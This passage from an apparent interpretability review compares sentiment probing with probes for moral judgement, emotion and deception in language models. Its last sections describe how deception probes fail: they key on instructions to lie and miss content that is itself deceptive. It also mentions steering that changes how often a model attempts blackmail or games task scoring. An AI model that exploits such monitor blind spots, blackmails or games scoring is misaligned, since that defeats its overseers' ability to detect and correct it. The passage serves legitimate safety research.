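A film review doesn't need an explicit cue like "morally", but the words around it can have the same effect. If the positive texts in a set ended in "Verdict:" and the negative ones in "Complaint:", a direction could separate the two groups without representing the reviewer's opinion. The template reviews avoid this by using the same surrounding words for positive and negative reviews. Liga and colleagues had to compare moral prompts with prompts about something else, which makes it much harder to keep the surrounding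 words the same.

### Labels that fit more than one concept

Mocking a crying child is morally worse than comforting one, but it is also a less pleasant scene, so a model's representation of the contrast could reflect either difference. Liga and colleagues therefore wrote control pairs that differ by a standard other than morality, such as prudence (inspecting a tent before a camping trip versus forgetting to), manners, taste or the quality of evidence.

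Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing which category each belonged to. Liga and colleagues kept 227 and dropped the 15 in which a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one. This requirement is stricter than the one sentiment researchers usually face, because an annotator of a film review only has to judge whether it is positive, even if it is positive for several reasons.

To measure the role of attention heads, they patched one head's output at a time from the better version of a pair into the worse one. They then divided the size of each head's effect by the total for all heads,

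$$\text{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'}|e_{ih'}|},$$

where $e_{ih}$ is the effect of head $h$ on pair $i$. In each of 14 models, they followed the ten heads that an earlier search on moral prompts had singled out.

Those heads were no more important for moral pairs than for pairs about other norms. With "morally" in the prompt, the ratio of their share on moral pairs to their share on the other pairs was 1.00 (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, it was 0.90. The heads' share was about a fifth larger on pairs about other norms than on pairs that describe things. But in prompts without "morally", it was just as large on pairs in which something good or bad happened to a person and nobody's conduct was in question.

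The heads are important for evaluation in general. On a separate set of ethical scenarios, removing them reduced the model's preference for acceptable conduct by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. A researcher who used only moral prompts and a random control would have called these heads a moral circuit. Liga and colleagues also found that comparing each head's raw effects on moral and neutral prompts flagged 442 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B, because nearly every head had a larger effect on the moral prompts.

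The models distinguish the standards. When completing "is a matter of" after a phrase, they ranked the annotators' standard first of the five in 81% to 92% of cases. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the direction associated with moral words weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2% to 11%, more than on the other pairs. But most of what determines a moral verdict is shared with other judgements.

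Researchers can't tell from film reviews whether the sentiment direction is specific to opinions or also represents what is good or bad in general, since either kind of direction would separate "wonderful" from "dreadful". To find out, they would need controls like the tent example, in which one version is clearly worse but nobody expresses an opinion.

Emotion is also hard to label because a conversation has more than one participant. In the Tylenol prompt, "happy" is a reasonable label for the user and "terrified" for the situation. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from the tone of the reply. Scores at the end of the user's message hardly correlated with scores at the colon just before the model's reply (0.11). Scores at the colon also predicted the emotion in the reply better, with a correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.59 for scores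 at the end of the user's message. A researcher who read the score at the wrong token would be less likely to notice the mistake on a review with one author.

### Answers that do not repeat the cue

Moving a state towards "dreadful" could raise the logit of "terrible" simply because the two words are similar. The steering experiment in *Emotions Where Art Thou* has a stronger form of this weakness, because it trained for the same answer it measured. Reichman and colleagues trained a small network to shift a model's states so that the model named the target emotion when asked. For English text in Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts on which the model named that emotion rose from 9% to 83%, averaged over nine emotions.

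Reichman and colleagues contrast this kind of result with the 53.5% flip rate that Tigges and colleagues found on SST. But Tigges and colleagues did not train their direction on SST, whereas Reichman and colleagues trained their network to produce the same emotion word that they then counted. A high score therefore shows that the model can be made to give that answer. DAS has the same problem, and a trained network has more freedom to fit its target than a single direction does. The training objective also penalised large changes to the final state, which limits side effects but does not show that the model normally reaches its answer this way.

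Sofroniew and colleagues tested emotion vectors on a task whose answers have nothing to do with the emotion word. They asked the model to choose between pairs of activities labelled A and B, and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players and are higher for activities that win more comparisons. They then added an emotion vector at the tokens describing half of the 64 activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with an even chance of being preferred would then have a 77% chance with "blissful" and a 15% chance with "hostile".

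They repeated this with 35 emotion vectors. The more strongly an emotion's score had correlated with the model's original preferences, the more adding its vector changed those preferences, with a correlation of 0.85. Simply disturbing the model would not produce that pattern. The added vectors were large, at half the average length of the model's states, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how much emotion vectors matter in an ordinary conversation.

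Valence alone might explain the result, since the model prefers pleasant activities and the vectors range from pleasant to unpleasant. The experiment is good evidence that something like valence affects choices, but weaker evidence that each of the 171 emotions has its own effect. A better test would look for behaviour on which two equally unpleasant emotions have opposite effects. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that emotion vectors change how often the model attempts blackmail or games the scoring of a task, and opposite effects might appear in those behaviours.

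Sometimes a concept is present in a model's internal states but does not affect its answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz gave the example of moral framing, and *Decoded but Unused* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers wrote 100 dilemmas based on *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. Each dilemma has sympathetic, condemning and abstract versions of the same event, followed by a yes-or-no question. They gave these to two versions of Gemma-3-4B, one only pretrained and one also trained to follow instructions.

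| Measure | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for the framing, best layer | 92% | 97% |
| Sympathetic minus condemning, in "Yes" over "No" logits | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| 95% interval for that shift | -0.09 to 0.16 | 9.48 to 14.82 |
| Cosine between framing and answer directions, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The answer direction here is the one that raises "Yes" relative to "No" at the output. Both models represent the framing, but it changes the answer only in the instruction-tuned model, a difference that a probe would not have revealed.

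The null result might occur because a pretrained model continues text and doesn't treat "Yes" and "No" as answers to the question. In that case, no feature of the story would affect them. Sentiment templates avoid this problem because a verdict is a natural next word after "This movie is". This explanation should be checked by testing whether the pretrained model's answers respond to some other feature of the same prompts. If they do, that would strengthen the claim that the model represents the framing but doesn't use it.

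The causal evidence from the instruction-tuned model is stronger. *Decoded but Unused* reports that patching the layer 20 state at the last token recovered 89% of the difference between framings when a condemning version supplied the state, and 52% in the opposite direction. Replacing the outputs of ten attention heads with their averages reduced the shift from 12.18 to 5.04, but doing the same to random heads did not reduce it. In ten dilemmas whose versions had similar length and emotional vocabulary, the shift was still 10.78, so pleasant words alone don't explain it.

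The sympathetic version was meant to soften the verdict, but in 17 of the 100 dilemmas it made the verdict harsher or left it unchanged. The narrator was the wrongdoer in 15 of those 17. The label described the tone of the text, while the verdict also depended on what the narrator had done. Tone and content also conflict in positive reviews of grim films, but there the sentiment label is supposed to measure the reviewer's opinion.

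### Text that is meant to mislead

Deception lacks nearly all of sentiment's advantages. Researchers usually evaluate deception probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive text a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* shows that a near-perfect score can be misleading. Its five probes were trained on Instructed-Pairs, a dataset in which the system prompt determines whether an answer counts as honest or deceptive and the answer itself is identical in both cases. Three of the probes scored 1.000 on new texts of this kind. The best score was 0.992 on AI Liar, a second dataset with the same design, but only 0.706 on Roleplaying, where the content of the answer makes it deceptive.

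The probes had probably learned to detect prompts that called for deception. Similarly, a sentiment vector made from requests for good and bad reviews may represent the request rather than the review. This is a minor problem for sentiment, because the request and the opinion usually agree. But a deception monitor that relied on the request would miss a model that deceives without being told to, which is the case people most want to catch.

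Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, also conclude that pairs of instructions capture the intent to deceive rather than particular kinds of deceptive content. In their experiments, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. The best single probe for all kinds of deception improved AUC by 0.032. Matching a probe to each kind improved it by 0.108, although this figure depends on choosing the probes after seeing the results. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that a similar gain is possible when the kind of deception is known in advance. These results seem to support Tigges and colleagues, who called the idea of a single deception direction naive.

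Kumar (2026) reports more encouraging results in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*. Probes with AUROC scores above 0.96 on clean benchmarks became unreliable when the style of the text changed. After training on varied styles, they averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles absent from the training data, in models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. Much of the original weakness therefore came from narrow training data, which researchers can fix. Still, a change of style is an easier test than a change in the kind of lie, such as the change from Instructed-Pairs to Roleplaying.

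Probes may work better in larger models, but the evidence is mixed. A logistic regression probe from Apollo Research scores 0.964 on Roleplaying with Llama-3.3-70B. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* suggests that scale explains the gap between this score and the paper's own 0.706, citing Marks and Tegmark's finding about truth. Kumar's probes at first did worse in the larger model, but the difference disappeared once the training texts were more varied. Probes therefore need the same training data before a difference between models can be attributed to size.

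Hidden emotions are a useful parallel because a character who conceals anger also says one thing while the story implies another. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker had, including in dialogues where the speaker hid it. On held-out dialogues with hidden emotions, the probe was right 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But a second test, on a large collection of natural documents, showed a problem that the first had not. The passages with the highest scores contained little recognisable emotion, and Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that the probe had learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues.

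Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that an edit trained to remove a behaviour may suppress it through a route that the network doesn't normally use, and leave the usual route intact. They haven't tested this. If it happened with sentiment, a model might still write an unpleasant review now and then, whereas with deception, developers might believe they had removed a behaviour that could return under other conditions.

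### What a pass on sentiment is worth

*Decoded but Unused* directly compares sentiment with moral framing. Konrad and colleagues wrote 30 pairs of positive and negative descriptions of food, music, places and weather, and calculated a framing direction from them. At layer 25, the moral direction had a cosine of 0.307 with the answer direction, compared with 0.022 for the sentiment direction. Sentiment reached its own peak of 0.140 at layer 32. A researcher who used these sentiment pairs to choose a layer for studying moral framing would have chosen the wrong one.

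They conclude that the pathway at layer 25 requires moral content. This seems to conflict with what Liga and colleagues found, that moral verdicts depend on heads for general evaluation. The two studies used different models and measures, so both may be right. But the sentiment pairs were about things, and Liga and colleagues found that these heads mattered less for descriptions of things than for good or bad events in a person's life. Testing layer 25 on stories about good and bad luck, with nobody to blame, would show whether it responds to morality or to what happens to people.

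Sentiment is still a sensible first test because it can reveal faults that would be hard to see with other concepts, such as the tendency of DAS to exceed the whole state's effect and the tendency of CCS to follow a planted word.

Success on sentiment shows only that a method works when one prominent difference separates the texts and the model readily uses that difference to answer. Concepts that don't meet these conditions need further tests. A truth direction has to separate true from false statements even when they are negated, and a moral direction has to affect moral verdicts more than judgements about manners or prudence. A deception probe has to work on answers that are themselves misleading, from a model that nobody told to lie.
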